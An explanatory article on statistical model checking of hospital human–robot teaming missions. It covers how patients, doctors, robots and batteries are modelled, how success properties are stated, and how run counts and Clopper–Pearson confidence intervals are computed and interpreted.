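# Statistical model checking of human–machine teaming missions: estimating mission outcomes and judging what the estimates guarantee

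## What statistical model checking is and what a mission estimate says

Statistical model checking (SMC) is a method for estimating how likely a system is to meet a precisely stated requirement. An analyst describes the system in a probabilistic model, and a program simulates that model many times. The program then reports the share of simulations that meet the requirement as its estimate, with a margin of error. Researchers have applied SMC to hardware, biology and computer security. Since 2020, a group at the Politecnico di Milano has also applied it to missions that people and robots carry out together, mostly in hospitals. The main worked examples come from this group's papers.

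### A mission shared by people and a robot

Such joint work is usually called human–machine teaming. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) define it as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. They distinguish it from two overlapping terms, human–machine interaction, where a person might just make decisions through an interface, and human–autonomy teaming, where the machine is an autonomous agent with its own role.

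Bersani, Camilli and colleagues describe a hospital mission in *Towards Better Trust in Human-Machine Teaming through Explainable Dependability*. A robot goes to the entrance of a ward, meets a patient and leads them to the waiting room. It then finds the doctor and follows them to a storage room, where they fetch equipment, then back to the doctor's office. Finally, the robot goes back for the patient and brings them to the doctor, who has stayed in the office. The mission succeeds if the team completes these steps within a time limit that the designer sets.

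Neither the robot nor the people can finish the job alone, and much of the uncertainty comes from the people. The patient may ignore an instruction, stop halfway down the corridor, or tire. The doctor sets the pace on the way to the storage room. So the designer cannot calculate how long the mission will take just by dividing the total distance by the robot's speed.

### From model to estimate

The model is a description of how each participant passes from one situation to the next, with a probability wherever the outcome is uncertain. In the model of Bersani and colleagues, a patient who is standing still and receives the command to go either starts walking, with a certain probability, or refuses. Fatigue rises while the patient walks and falls while they rest. (Technically the model is a network of stochastic hybrid automata: state machines with continuously changing variables and random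 elements.)

A run is one simulated execution of the mission. The program uses random numbers to decide the outcome of each uncertain step, so in one run the patient obeys at once and in another they stop twice and everyone arrives late. The property is a statement that is true or false of each run, such as "all services are complete within 400 seconds". A deadline like this limits the length of every run, because the program can always determine by then whether the property holds.

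The success probability, p, is the probability that a run of the model satisfies the property. Its true value is unknown, so it is estimated by the share of runs that succeed. The success probability depends heavily on the property. In *Specification, stochastic modeling and analysis of interactive service robotic applications*, Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues (2023) modelled a mission almost identical to the one above. With the same people, robot and corridors, they estimated its success probability at 0.933 for a limit of 400 seconds, 0.706 for 350 seconds and 0.419 for 300 seconds.

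Every such estimate also comes with a half-width and a confidence level. The half-width is half the length of the reported interval, so a half-width of 0.05 around 0.706 gives an interval from 0.656 to 0.756. The confidence level, typically 95%, describes how reliably the procedure produces intervals that contain p. People often misread it, so there is a fuller explanation below.

### Sampling runs or computing the probability exactly

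Exact probabilistic model checking finds p without simulation. The tool builds a representation of every state the model can reach and the probability of each step between states, then solves the resulting equations. For a small model, this is usually the better choice because it is quick and has no sampling error.

Each new component multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state-space explosion. Suppose the hospital mission is modelled on a coarse grid, with 100 possible positions each for the patient, the doctor and the robot, 100 levels of battery charge, and 100 levels of fatigue for each of the two people. This gives 100⁶ combinations, or a trillion, without counting the stage of the mission or the time. The grid is also a distortion, because fatigue and charge vary continuously and the model as written therefore has infinitely many states. Younes and Simmons point out in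 *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* that numerical methods are feasible only for restricted classes of systems. A simulator only has to advance each variable along its curve, one run at a time.

Younes and Simmons had proposed sampling as a way round the problem in 2002, in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*. Their procedure needs only a program that can generate sample runs from the model. It tests whether p reaches a required value, and it keeps the probability of a wrong answer below limits that the user chooses. Two years later, Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues (2004), in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking*, estimated p itself, using a number of runs that the user can calculate in advance. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and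 Expected Rewards*, credit these two teams with the original papers on SMC.

Hérault and colleagues also compared their sampling tool with PRISM, an exact checker, on a standard puzzle in which philosophers sit round a table with one fork per philosopher, and each needs two forks to eat. The property they checked was that whenever a philosopher is hungry, some philosopher eventually eats. Both tools ran on the same workstation, which had 512 MB of memory.

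| Philosophers | States in the model | PRISM, exact | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64,858 | 0.87 s | 56 s |
| 10 | 4.21 × 10⁹ | 11.8 s | 125 s |
| 20 | 1.77 × 10¹⁹ | 137 s | 387 s |
| 25 | 1.14 × 10²⁴ | 2,470 s | 531 s |
| 30 | – | out of memory | 823 s |
| 100 | – | out of memory | 8,364 s |

PRISM was faster up to 20 philosophers, helped by a compressed representation of the states. At 30 it ran out of memory. The sampling tool carried on, because it never stores more than one path at a time, and because the number of runs depends on the precision that the user wants and not on the number of states. (Longer runs still take longer to simulate, hence the rising times in the last column.)

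These timings are more than twenty years old, so they are not a reliable guide to how today's tools compare. The difference in memory use remains, however. Budde and colleagues still describe SMC as needing constant memory regardless of model size, and they report that, used judiciously, it easily beats exact tools in competitions that accept statistical answers. PRISM now offers both methods, and the *Statistical Model Checking* page of its manual recommends sampling for very large models on which normal model checking is infeasible.

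An exact checker returns a single number, correct up to numerical error, and further digits take little extra computation. Numerical error can be serious, though. Budde and colleagues recall that a common stopping rule in exact tools could produce arbitrarily wrong results until researchers noticed and fixed the problem. SMC returns an interval and a confidence level, and halving the interval's half-width takes roughly four times as many runs. So there is little reason to sample if an exact tool can handle the model, but exact tools can't handle most missions with tired patients and draining batteries.

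### Reading 0.812 ± 0.05

Besides the full hospital mission, Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues analysed a much shorter one, in which a robot leads a young, healthy person from an office to a cupboard. For a limit of 50 seconds, their model checker, Uppaal, generated 250 runs and estimated the probability of success as 0.812 ± 0.05, at a 95% confidence level. This means that, in the model, the probability that the person and the robot arrive within 50 seconds is estimated to lie between 0.762 and 0.862. The procedure is meant to give an interval that contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated analyses.

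This is a claim about the model, not yet about real people in a real corridor. Here p is the value that an endless series of simulated escorts would settle on. It follows from the walking speed, stopping habit and floor plan that the designers specified.

The remaining 0.188 is not the probability of failure, because a run that merely needs more time counts as neither a success nor a failure. Lestingi, Manglaviti and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of human errors on interactive service robotic scenarios*, explain that in the group's framework a mission fails only if the robot's battery runs flat or a person reaches the maximum level of fatigue. In this escort the person is fit and the battery is charged, and the 0.188 comes from people who stop on the way and arrive late.

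The 95% confidence level concerns what happens when the entire analysis is repeated many times, each time with fresh random runs and a newly computed interval. The intervals vary, but p stays the same. Budde and colleagues call the long-run share of intervals that contain p the coverage, and they call a method sound if its coverage is at least the stated confidence level for every value of p. With a sound method at 95%, about 950 or more of a thousand intervals should contain p. The "95%" in a tool's output is a setting, and it is a guarantee only if the tool's method is sound. Budde and colleagues found that many existing tools use unsound methods, whose results are wrong more often than the tools claim.

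The 95% describes the procedure before anyone has seen the runs, so it is not the probability that p lies between 0.762 and 0.862, the interval these runs produced. Suppose someone computed p for this model exactly and got 0.90. A sound procedure would still produce intervals containing 0.90 at least 95% of the time, but this interval would be one of the exceptions, and the probability that p lies inside it would be zero.

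To calculate a probability for p given the runs, as Bayesian statistics does, an analyst needs a prior, which is a probability for each possible value of p before the first run. A confidence interval doesn't require one. An analyst with good independent reasons to believe that p is near 0.90 could look at the same 250 runs and reasonably give the interval much less than a 95% probability of containing p. With no strong prior opinion and a few hundred runs, the two readings tend to give similar numbers, which is probably why confusing them does so little visible damage. The numbers diverge when the analyst knows a lot beforehand, or when somebody runs fifty variants of a mission and reports the one that looks best.

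The specialist literature contains the same slip. In their 2002 paper Younes and Simmons first require, correctly, that the procedure reject a true property with a probability of at most α. One page later they write the guarantee with the condition reversed, as the probability that the property is true once the procedure has rejected it. That is a different quantity, and it depends on how plausible the property was to start with. Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues, for their part, give the label "Bayesian" to an interval that they compute by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses no prior. (The formula borrows the Beta distribution, a familiar object in Bayesian work, and that may be where the label comes from.)

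### Sampling error, model error and property error

Even if the statistics are correct and the designer reads the interval correctly, the estimate can still be a bad guide to what happens in the hospital. It helps to distinguish the possible causes because they have different remedies.

Sampling error arises because the program stopped after 250 runs. Another 250 runs would have given a slightly different estimate. This is the only kind of error that SMC bounds. If the method is sound, the half-width and confidence level give the bound, and enough additional runs can make the error as small as required.

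Model error arises when the model's parameters or structure are wrong, and more simulation runs do not correct it. Suppose a mission succeeds only if the patient obeys four instructions in a row, and the designer sets the probability of obeying each at 0.95. The model's success probability is then 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If real patients obey each instruction with probability 0.85, the true success probability is about 0.52. A million runs would shrink the interval's half-width to less than 0.001, but the interval would still be centred near 0.81.

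Structural errors can be harder to spot because no single number looks wrong. For example, *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human--Robot Teams* (2016) describes a model of a robot handing an object to a person. The robot waits until its sensors report that the person's gaze, hand pressure and position are all correct, and it gives up after 100 seconds. The analysis puts the success rate close to 100%, but in this version of the model the person always responds correctly, so the handover can fail only by timing out. The paper states this assumption, but a reader who saw only the percentage would learn almost nothing about how the robot handles someone who looks away.

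Property error is a mismatch between the formal statement and what people care about. It can occur even when the model is excellent and the estimate is accurate. In the largest mission that Lestingi, Zerla and colleagues analysed, one robot serves two patients and two doctors, and the estimated probability of finishing within 1,500 seconds is 0.920. That figure alone would probably satisfy a designer, but the same model puts the average peak fatigue of the elderly, sick patient at about 0.60, on a scale where 1 is complete exhaustion. When the researchers changed the order of service to give this patient longer to rest, peak fatigue fell to about 0.38, while the estimated probability of success rose only from 0.920 to 0.950.

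In the group's first escort study, *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues (2020) left arrival out of the property and estimated how likely the patient was to pass out from exhaustion while the robot was still moving. Their model was crude, with an endless hallway and a robot that did not respond to the patient's fatigue. The estimated probability was negligible for the first five minutes and passed 90% after two hours.

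## Building the model of the team and stating mission success

The collapse probabilities in the 2020 escort study come from three small state machines and one equation for fatigue. The later hospital missions add people who may ignore an instruction, a doctor who leads the way, and a controller that monitors everyone. The designers had to choose how to model each part, and some of these choices change the final probability far more than sampling error does.

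### Stochastic hybrid automata

A stochastic hybrid automaton is a state machine whose variables change continuously while it stays in one state. Chance can decide how long it stays there, which state it enters next and how fast the variables change. Lestingi and colleagues explain this in their 2023 framework paper with the example of a heated room.

The room has a temperature T and three locations (states): cooling, heating fast and heating slowly. While the room cools, T follows dT/dt = −T/R, with R constant. While it heats, dT/dt = θ − T/R, where θ is the heating strength. A second automaton represents the thermostat. When T drops to a lower threshold, the thermostat switches on and sends a message, and the room leaves its cooling location at the same instant. The room then heats slowly if the window is open and fast if the window is closed. The simulator chooses whether the window is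 open or closed by a weighted coin toss, and draws θ from a different normal distribution for each case.

The formal definition consists of these parts:

| Part | What it specifies | In the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| Locations, one of them initial | The situations the automaton can be in | Cooling, heating fast, heating slowly |
| Variables | Continuous quantities, clocks, constants, and counters that change only in jumps | T, R, θ |
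| Flow conditions | The differential equation for each variable in each location | dT/dt = −T/R while cooling |
| Parameter distributions | Random values that the simulator draws on entering a location | θ, normally distributed |
| Invariants | Conditions that must hold for the automaton to stay in a location | T at or above the lower threshold while cooling |
| Channels | The messages that automata can exchange | "on", "off" |
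| Edges | The possible jumps, each with a message, a condition and changes to variables | From cooling to heating on receiving "on" |
| Delay distributions | The waiting time before a jump whose timing is open | Not needed, because the threshold fixes the moment |
| Edge probabilities | The chance of each jump when several are possible | Window closed or open |

To simulate several automata together, the program draws a waiting time for each one that can jump without receiving a message. The distribution is uniform if there is a latest moment for the jump and exponential if there isn't. The program moves every variable along its curve for the shortest of these waiting times. Then the automaton with that waiting time jumps, along with any automaton that receives the accompanying message. The program then draws new waiting times and repeats these steps.

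### The escort study of 2020

In the escort study, Lestingi and colleagues modelled the robot, its battery and the patient as separate automata. The robot stands idle for an exponentially distributed time, then either sets off or starts recharging. The paper gives no probability for this choice, so the outcome depends on how the simulator resolves open choices. When the robot sets off, it accelerates at 50 cm/s² to a top speed of 65 cm/s and later slows to a stop.

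The patient starts and stops when the robot does, and walks at 65 cm/s. They cannot refuse or ask for a rest. Their automaton has three locations (idle, moving and passed out), and they pass out when their fatigue F reaches 1.

The researchers estimated the probability that, within a given time, the patient passes out while the robot is accelerating or moving. This probability was negligible for the first five minutes and above 90% after two hours. In one plotted sample run, the patient collapsed at about 5,000 seconds, after walking for about 16 minutes without stopping.

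### How the fatigue equation decides who collapses

The researchers take their fatigue curve from the ergonomics literature and set its rate λ to 0.005 per second. For someone who starts fresh, fatigue after t seconds of walking is F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), which gives 0.78 after 5 minutes, 0.95 after 10 and 0.989 after 15. Fatigue approaches 1 but never reaches it, so a patient on this curve would never pass out. Yet the paper says this rate means full exhaustion after about 15 minutes.

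The explanation is that the automaton contains the slope of the curve, λe^(−λt), and not the curve itself. The clock t restarts at zero with every walk, but F carries over from whatever happened before. What follows is our own calculation from the published equations. If the patient sets out with residual fatigue F₀, adding up the slope gives

F(t) = F₀ + 1 − e^(−λt),

which reaches 1 when e^(−λt) = F₀, that is, after ln(1/F₀)/λ seconds. For F₀ = 0.01 this is 4.605/0.005 = 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes. A patient with no residual fatigue can walk forever, and one with a trace of it collapses in a quarter of an hour.

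The slope depends only on how long the current walk has lasted, so each walk adds an amount of fatigue fixed by its length. Each rest likewise subtracts an amount fixed by its length. Fatigue in this model is in effect a running total, and a longer mission allows more chances for long walks and short rests to push the total up to 1.

In a follow-up paper, *Formal Verification of Human-Robot Interaction in Healthcare Scenarios*, Lestingi, Askarpour and colleagues treat residual fatigue differently, using the curve F(t) = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−λt). With this curve, a tired patient has less capacity left to lose, and F stays below 1 however long they walk. The table compares the two versions at λ = 0.005, again by our own calculation.

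| Residual fatigue at the start | 2020 slope: reaches 1 | Later curve: reaches 1 | Later curve: reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 15.4 min |
| 0.01 | 15.4 min | never | 15.3 min |
| 0.10 | 7.7 min | never | 15.0 min |
| 0.50 | 2.3 min | never | 13.0 min |

So if the escort study had used the later curve and kept its rule that the patient passes out at exactly 1, the probability of collapse after two hours would have been zero, apart from numerical error, instead of more than 90%. Running more simulations would not have revealed a problem with either figure.

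The sensible fix is to define exhaustion as some level below 1, but the time to exhaustion then depends on the level chosen. In the follow-up, a healthy young person has the same rate of 0.005 as in the escort study but can walk for about 23 minutes before exhaustion, rather than 15. The curve reaches 0.989 after 15 minutes and 0.999 after 23, so the two papers seem to use different, unstated cut-offs.

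The follow-up and the 2023 paper also give the wrong slope for fatigue during walking, F₀λe^(−λt), which implies that a fully rested person would never tire. This is probably a misprint, because the rule that updates the fatigue sensor in both papers follows the correct curve. But a model rebuilt from the printed slope would simulate the patient's fatigue very differently.

### The patient and the doctor

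*Explainable Human-Machine Teaming using Model Checking and Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) models the hospital mission with five automata: patient, doctor, robot, battery and orchestrator. The orchestrator is the controller, which gives orders to the robot and instructions to the people, who can ignore them.

The patient is either standing and recovering or walking and tiring. At each switch, the simulator draws a new rate of fatigue or recovery from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the patient's age and health. To justify the random rates, Lestingi and colleagues cite experiments in which a normal distribution fitted the variation across subjects well, and other work that found variation in the same person from one bout of exertion to the next. The model represents both kinds of variation with the same draw, so a simulated patient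 who tires unusually fast on the first walk is no more likely than others of the same age and health to do so on the second. Over a long mission, good and bad draws partly cancel out, so the model probably understates how often a persistently frail patient gets into trouble.

The average rates matter a great deal. In the follow-up study, Lestingi and colleagues had a robot lead three different people along the same hospital corridor:

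| Person | Fatigue rate | Recovery rate | Walking speed | Time limit | Probability of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, healthy | 0.005 | 0.005 | 18 cm/s | 300 s | 0.717–0.817 |
| Elderly, healthy | 0.008 | 0.0035 | 8 cm/s | 300 s | 0.8–0.9 |
| Severe respiratory disease | 0.025 | 0.001 | 5 cm/s | 1,000 s | below 0.098 |

The third patient almost never arrives because the orchestrator orders a rest when fatigue passes 0.9 and lets them continue only when it has dropped to 0.3. At a recovery rate of 0.001, that takes ln(3)/0.001, or about 1,100 seconds, which is longer than the whole time limit. (It is odd that the elderly person does slightly better than the young one at less than half the speed. The two intervals overlap a little, so this may be chance.)

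The compliance probability is the chance that the patient follows an instruction. Bersani and colleagues set it to 0.99 for a patient they call "focused" and 0.95 for a "nominal" one. Over ten instructions, the focused patient has about a 10% chance of ignoring at least one, and the nominal patient about 40%. The simulator makes an independent draw for every instruction, so a patient who has just ignored three in a row is as likely as ever to obey the fourth. Real inattention tends to persist from one instruction to the next, and the models of human error covered later are attempts to represent its causes.

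Patients also start and stop for no reason that the model represents. At every sensor reading, the simulator draws a number between 0 and a maximum, and the patient changes what they are doing if the number reaches a threshold. The probability of a change at each reading is 1 minus the threshold divided by the maximum. If this probability is 0.02 and the sensors report once a second, the patient has a 30% chance of walking for a minute without a spontaneous stop. With sensors that report twice a second and the same threshold, the chance falls to 9%. The new sensors make the simulated patient more erratic, so the designer has to adjust the threshold whenever the reading interval changes.

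The doctor in this mission knows the way and leads, so the orchestrator does not instruct them to set off. It can only instruct them to stop, which it does when their fatigue becomes alarming. When the doctor starts walking depends on the same random draw that makes a patient wander. According to the published description, then, a doctor with a low tendency to act spontaneously is also slow to leave the office. The service ends when the doctor is close to the destination and the robot is close to the doctor.

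Designers don't normally see these probabilities. They write a short text that gives each person a starting position, a speed, a health profile and a "free will" profile, such as low or normal. A program then turns the text into automata. For the doctor–patient mission, Lestingi and colleagues needed 235 words of this text to generate a network with 863 elements. This saves a lot of work, but a designer who types "normal" accepts a compliance probability that someone else chose.

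### The robot, its battery and the orchestrator

The robot's automaton has locations for standing idle, accelerating, moving at top speed, turning and decelerating. The modelled robot never breaks down. Both it and the people are represented as single points, because the designers assume that lower-level software in the robot prevents collisions. In the 2023 framework, the models of the robot, battery and orchestrator contain no randomness, so the uncertainty in a mission comes from the people and, to a small extent, from random delays in the sensor messages.

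The battery model has changed from paper to paper. The escort study used three constant rates: the charge falls by 0.035 percentage points per second from 100% to 80%, by 0.008 down to 20%, and by 0.055 from there to empty. This gives about 2.3 hours of use, which the paper rounds to 2.5. The follow-up replaced the straight lines with an exponential curve,

C(t) = 100 − (100 − C₀)e^(ρt),

where C₀ is the charge at the start and ρ the discharge rate. As printed, this has a flaw much like the one in the fatigue slope. If C₀ is exactly 100, the bracket is zero and the battery stays full forever. The experiments in that paper all started with a full battery.

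For the 2023 framework, Lestingi and colleagues measured a real robot, a TurtleBot3, over three complete cycles of discharging and recharging, and fitted a cubic curve to its voltage:

Q(t) = d₀ − d₁t − 2d₂t² − d₃t³.

The coefficients d₁, d₂ and d₃ come from the measurements, and d₀ is the voltage when discharging begins. On a fourth cycle not used for the fit, the largest error was 0.54%. The battery curve is the best-supported part of the model. However, t counts from the start of the current discharge, so a battery that begins half empty follows the early part of the curve, as if it were fully charged. The difference should be small over a mission of a few minutes.

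The orchestrator compares the sensor readings with thresholds at fixed intervals. It starts a robot-led walk only if the person is rested enough, the battery has enough charge, and the person and robot are close together. It stops the walk if the person becomes too tired, the person and robot get too far apart, the charge falls too low, or the person has arrived.

Suppose a rested patient is waiting at the entrance with the robot beside them. At its next check, the orchestrator finds every reading within limits and messages the robot and the patient at the same time. The robot accelerates. With probability 0.95 the patient sets off too, and the simulator draws their fatigue rate for this walk. Otherwise the patient stays put, the gap widens, and the orchestrator halts the robot until the patient comes closer, which happens only when a random draw makes them start walking spontaneously. In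 this model, the compliance probability determines how often such delays occur, and the rate of spontaneous decisions determines how long they last.

*Formal Modeling and Verification of Multi-Robot Interactive Scenarios in Service Settings* (Lestingi, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2022) extended the framework beyond leading, following and fetching to cover tasks that need close contact (such as feeding a patient), competition for the same piece of equipment, and fleets of robots that hand tasks over to one another.

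### Success within a time limit

Once the model exists, the designer has to state what counts as success. In the hospital mission, each of the four services has a flag that becomes true when the service is complete. The property is

◇≤τ (supplied₁ ∧ supplied₂ ∧ supplied₃ ∧ supplied₄).

The diamond means "at some moment", the subscript means "no later than τ seconds after the start", and ∧ means "and". A flag stays true once it is set, so the property holds exactly when the last service finishes by τ. Here are two invented runs, with τ = 400 seconds:

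| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reaches the waiting room | 92 s | 92 s |
| Doctor reaches the storage room | 150 s | 168 s |
| Doctor is back in the office | 214 s | 240 s |
| Patient reaches the doctor | 371 s | 428 s |
| Patient's peak fatigue | 0.91 | 0.47 |

In run A all four flags are true from 371 seconds onwards, so the property holds. In run B only three are true at 400 seconds, so the property doesn't hold, and the simulator can stop there without simulating the patient's arrival 28 seconds later. If these were the only two runs, the estimated success probability would be 0.5.

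Without a time limit, the simulator could never count run B as unsuccessful, because the patient might still arrive later. The answer would also be useless, because nearly every mission in which nobody collapses and the robot can reach its charger would count as a success, even if the patient arrived the next day. In this model, a patient who ignores an instruction will sooner or later start walking spontaneously, and the robot can recharge when its battery runs low.

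The estimate depends so heavily on the time limit that a designer who tries several limits can find one that makes almost any mission look good. The limit should therefore be based on the hospital's needs and set before anyone runs the analysis. It also has to allow for the orchestrator's reaction time. When Lestingi and colleagues evaluated real runs of the robot, they counted a mission as successful only if the last service ended at least one checking interval before the limit, because the orchestrator needs that long to register that the service has ended.

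Run A also shows that the property leaves out the patient's fatigue. The patient arrives on time with a fatigue of 0.91, perhaps because they ignored the instruction to rest, while the patient in the "unsuccessful" run is late but comfortable. The framework has a separate query for failure, which covers a flat battery and a fatigue of 1. The query works well for the battery. In one test the robot began with 0.8% charge, enough for two and a half minutes, but needed three and a half to reach the charging station, and the analysis correctly put the probability of failure at 1. The query is much weaker for fatigue. A walking patient's fatigue never reaches 1 on the published curve, so a failure probability near zero gives almost no information about how the patient fares.

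The designer has to state the harm explicitly, at a level that matters. One possibility is to require that the patient's fatigue F stay below 0.8 throughout:

□≤τ (F < 0.8),

where the square means "at every moment up to τ". A run then succeeds only if both statements hold. Run A fails this stricter test, and with τ raised to 450 seconds, run B would be the only one to pass.

Testing the two requirements together on each run is better than estimating them separately. If 90% of runs are on time and 90% are free of harm, the share that meet both requirements could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, depending on whether the late runs are also the harmful ones. The framework of Lestingi and colleagues generates only properties of the "at some moment" form. A designer could work around this by adding a flag that switches on when fatigue reaches 0.8, and requiring that at some moment all services are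 complete and the flag is still off.

### Averages

A second kind of question is about the expected value of a quantity instead of the probability of an event. To estimate average maximum fatigue, the simulator records a person's highest fatigue up to time τ in each run, then averages these values over all runs. It can do the same for the lowest battery charge. These estimates also need intervals, which the next section covers.

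Averages are useful for comparing missions. In the 2023 experiments, average peak fatigue was 0.021 for a young, healthy person who followed the robot to the cupboard and 0.20 for an elderly, sick person who led it along the same route. But an average, like a probability, depends on the time limit. Cutting the limit for the healthy person from 75 seconds to 34 lowered the average peak from 0.021 to 0.011 because many runs ended before the person finished walking.

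An average can also hide the cases that matter most. In the largest mission, the elderly, sick patient's average peak of about 0.60 could mean that the patient reaches about 0.6 in every run, or 0.3 in half the runs and 0.9 in the other half. The first is more plausible because the orchestrator in that mission told patients to rest at 0.6, but the average alone isn't enough to tell which is true. If the concern is that someone might reach 0.8, the designer should estimate the probability of that directly.

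### Other ways to represent people

The simulated patient has a body, a position and a set of random choices with fixed probabilities. The model does not include the patient's beliefs, misunderstandings or reasons for stopping. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes quite different ways in which other researchers have modelled people for verification in aviation.

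Task models break an activity down into smaller and smaller actions, such as the steps a pilot takes to change altitude. Analysts can check every order in which the steps might occur, but they have to add possible mistakes by hand. Cognitive models represent the reasoning that leads to an action, so mistakes can arise without analysts adding them, for example when the operator drops a goal too early. These models are much larger and therefore harder to verify. A smaller group of models uses logics of knowledge and belief. One of these, applied to the crash of Air France flight 447, reproduced the investigators' conclusion that the pilots no longer believed any of their cockpit displays, a loss of belief that a fatigue curve with a compliance probability could not express.

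Wang and Pinto also review the hidden states that psychologists use to explain performance, including workload, trust, boredom and situational awareness. They note that these states are hard to define precisely or measure directly, and that some critics regard them as folk psychology. Lestingi and colleagues suggest that stress or patience could join fatigue in their framework if somebody can describe them with equations or discrete states. Fatigue had measurements to start from, but a designer modelling patience would mostly be guessing, and the added detail would not necessarily make the model more accurate.

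Another approach treats the person as an opponent in a game. The analyst looks for a robot controller that reaches its goal whatever the person does, so the model needs no probabilities for human behaviour. Such a controller comes with a much stronger guarantee than an estimated success probability of 0.95. Lestingi and colleagues reject the approach for hospitals because it gives equal weight to every human action, however unlikely. That seems right for a question like "will the patient usually be on time?", since no robot can guarantee punctuality with a patient who refuses to move. The game approach is better for requirements such as never pinning someone against a door, because these must hold even in the worst case.

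Probabilistic models can express that some behaviour is more likely than other behaviour. Wang and Pinto found that the formal models they compared generally lacked support for uncertainty, which they attribute to the difficulty of verifying uncertain systems. Sampling avoids much of that difficulty, which is why the hospital models can combine random choices with continuously varying fatigue. However, each random choice needs a probability, and the analysis still produces an estimate when a compliance probability is wrong.

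## Choosing the number of runs and computing the interval

Once the designer has fixed the model and the property, each run gives a yes or a no. The simulator is in effect tossing a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p, and it makes no difference to the statistics whether the coin is a coin or a hospital ward with two tired people in it. If k of n runs succeed, the estimate is the share p̂ = k/n, and the probability of getting exactly k successes is

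C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. This formula needs every run to have the same p and to be independent of the others. Simulated runs meet both conditions because each starts from the same situation with fresh random numbers.

The share p̂ varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 0.5. The designer doesn't know p, so they can either choose an n large enough for every p or use the results so far to decide when to stop. Most tools use the results to decide, but most of them do so incorrectly.

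### A number of runs that works for every p

In 1959 Masashi Okamoto proved a bound on the probability that p̂ differs from p by more than a given amount. Wassily Hoeffding later generalised it, so tools name the bound after either man.

Take any positive number s. If p̂ exceeds p by at least ε, then k is at least n(p + ε), and so e^(sk) is at least e^(sn(p+ε)). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with mean m reaches a level c with probability at most m/c. The mean of e^(sk) is (1 − p + pe^s)ⁿ, so

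P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ [e^(−s(p+ε)) (1 − p + pe^s)]ⁿ.

Hoeffding showed that e^(−sp)(1 − p + pe^s) never exceeds e^(s²/8), whatever p is. That removes p from the bound and leaves e^(n(s²/8 − sε)). This is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same argument bounds the chance that p̂ is too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Requiring this to be at most δ gives

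n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.689, so a half-width of 0.05 requires 738 runs and a half-width of 0.01 requires 18,445.

Halving the half-width takes four times as many runs because ε is squared. Raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs because δ appears only inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.05, 95% confidence takes 738 runs, 99% takes 1,060, and 99.9% takes 1,521.

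The bound is safe but requires more runs than necessary. With 738 runs and p = 0.5, where p̂ varies most, an error of 0.05 is about 2.7 standard deviations. Errors at least that large occur in fewer than 1% of analyses, so the actual confidence is above 99%, although the user asked for only 95%.

### The Clopper–Pearson interval

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial probabilities themselves instead of a bound on them. Its lower limit is the value of p at which k or more successes would have a probability of exactly δ/2. Its upper limit is the value at which k or fewer successes would have that probability. In terms of the Beta distribution, which most statistical software includes, the interval is

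[B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1), B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k)],

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) variable falls with probability q. If no run succeeds the lower limit is 0, and if every run succeeds the upper limit is 1.

For a fixed n, this interval misses p only if the number of successes falls in one of two tails, each with probability at most δ/2. So it contains p with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever p is.

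The formula can be checked against the short escort from the hospital studies, for which Lestingi and colleagues reported 0.812 ± 0.05 after 250 runs. They did not give the number of successes, but 204 reproduces their result, with limits of 0.762 and 0.862. The share of successes, p̂, is then 0.816, slightly above the midpoint of 0.812, because the interval is not symmetrical around p̂.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) proved in *What Are the Odds?* that the interval is widest when half of the runs succeed. The designer can therefore choose n in advance by finding the smallest n for which this widest interval is narrow enough.

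| Half-width ε, at 95% confidence | Okamoto | Clopper–Pearson, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | about 400 |
| 0.025 | 2,952 | about 1,570 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 9,701 |

The figures for 0.01 come from Budde and colleagues. They recommend that tools stop using the Okamoto bound for probabilities because it needs nearly twice as many runs for the same guarantee.

This saving matters when the runs are slow. For the full doctor–patient mission with a limit of 350 seconds, Lestingi and colleagues needed 55 minutes of computing time to reach a half-width of 0.05. A half-width of 0.01 would take about 24 times as many runs, and therefore most of a day for a single configuration.

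### Why some analyses stop after 29 runs

The published hospital analyses use far fewer than 400 runs in some cases. In the short escort, the same half-width of 0.05 took these numbers of runs at different time limits:

| Time limit | Estimate | Runs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 s | 0.950 ± 0.05 | 29 | 0.4 min |
| 53 s | 0.859 ± 0.05 | 199 | 3.4 min |
| 50 s | 0.812 ± 0.05 | 250 | 3.2 min |
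| 40 s | 0.433 ± 0.05 | 395 | 4.3 min |
| 34 s | 0.239 ± 0.05 | 296 | 2.2 min |

Uppaal, which produced these figures, updates the interval as runs finish and stops when it is narrow enough. The number of runs needed is roughly 3.84 × p̂(1 − p̂)/ε², plus a few more because the Clopper–Pearson interval is conservative. The product p̂(1 − p̂) peaks at 0.25, so estimates near 0.5 need the most runs. Lestingi and colleagues likewise explain that fewer runs are needed when more of them have the same outcome.

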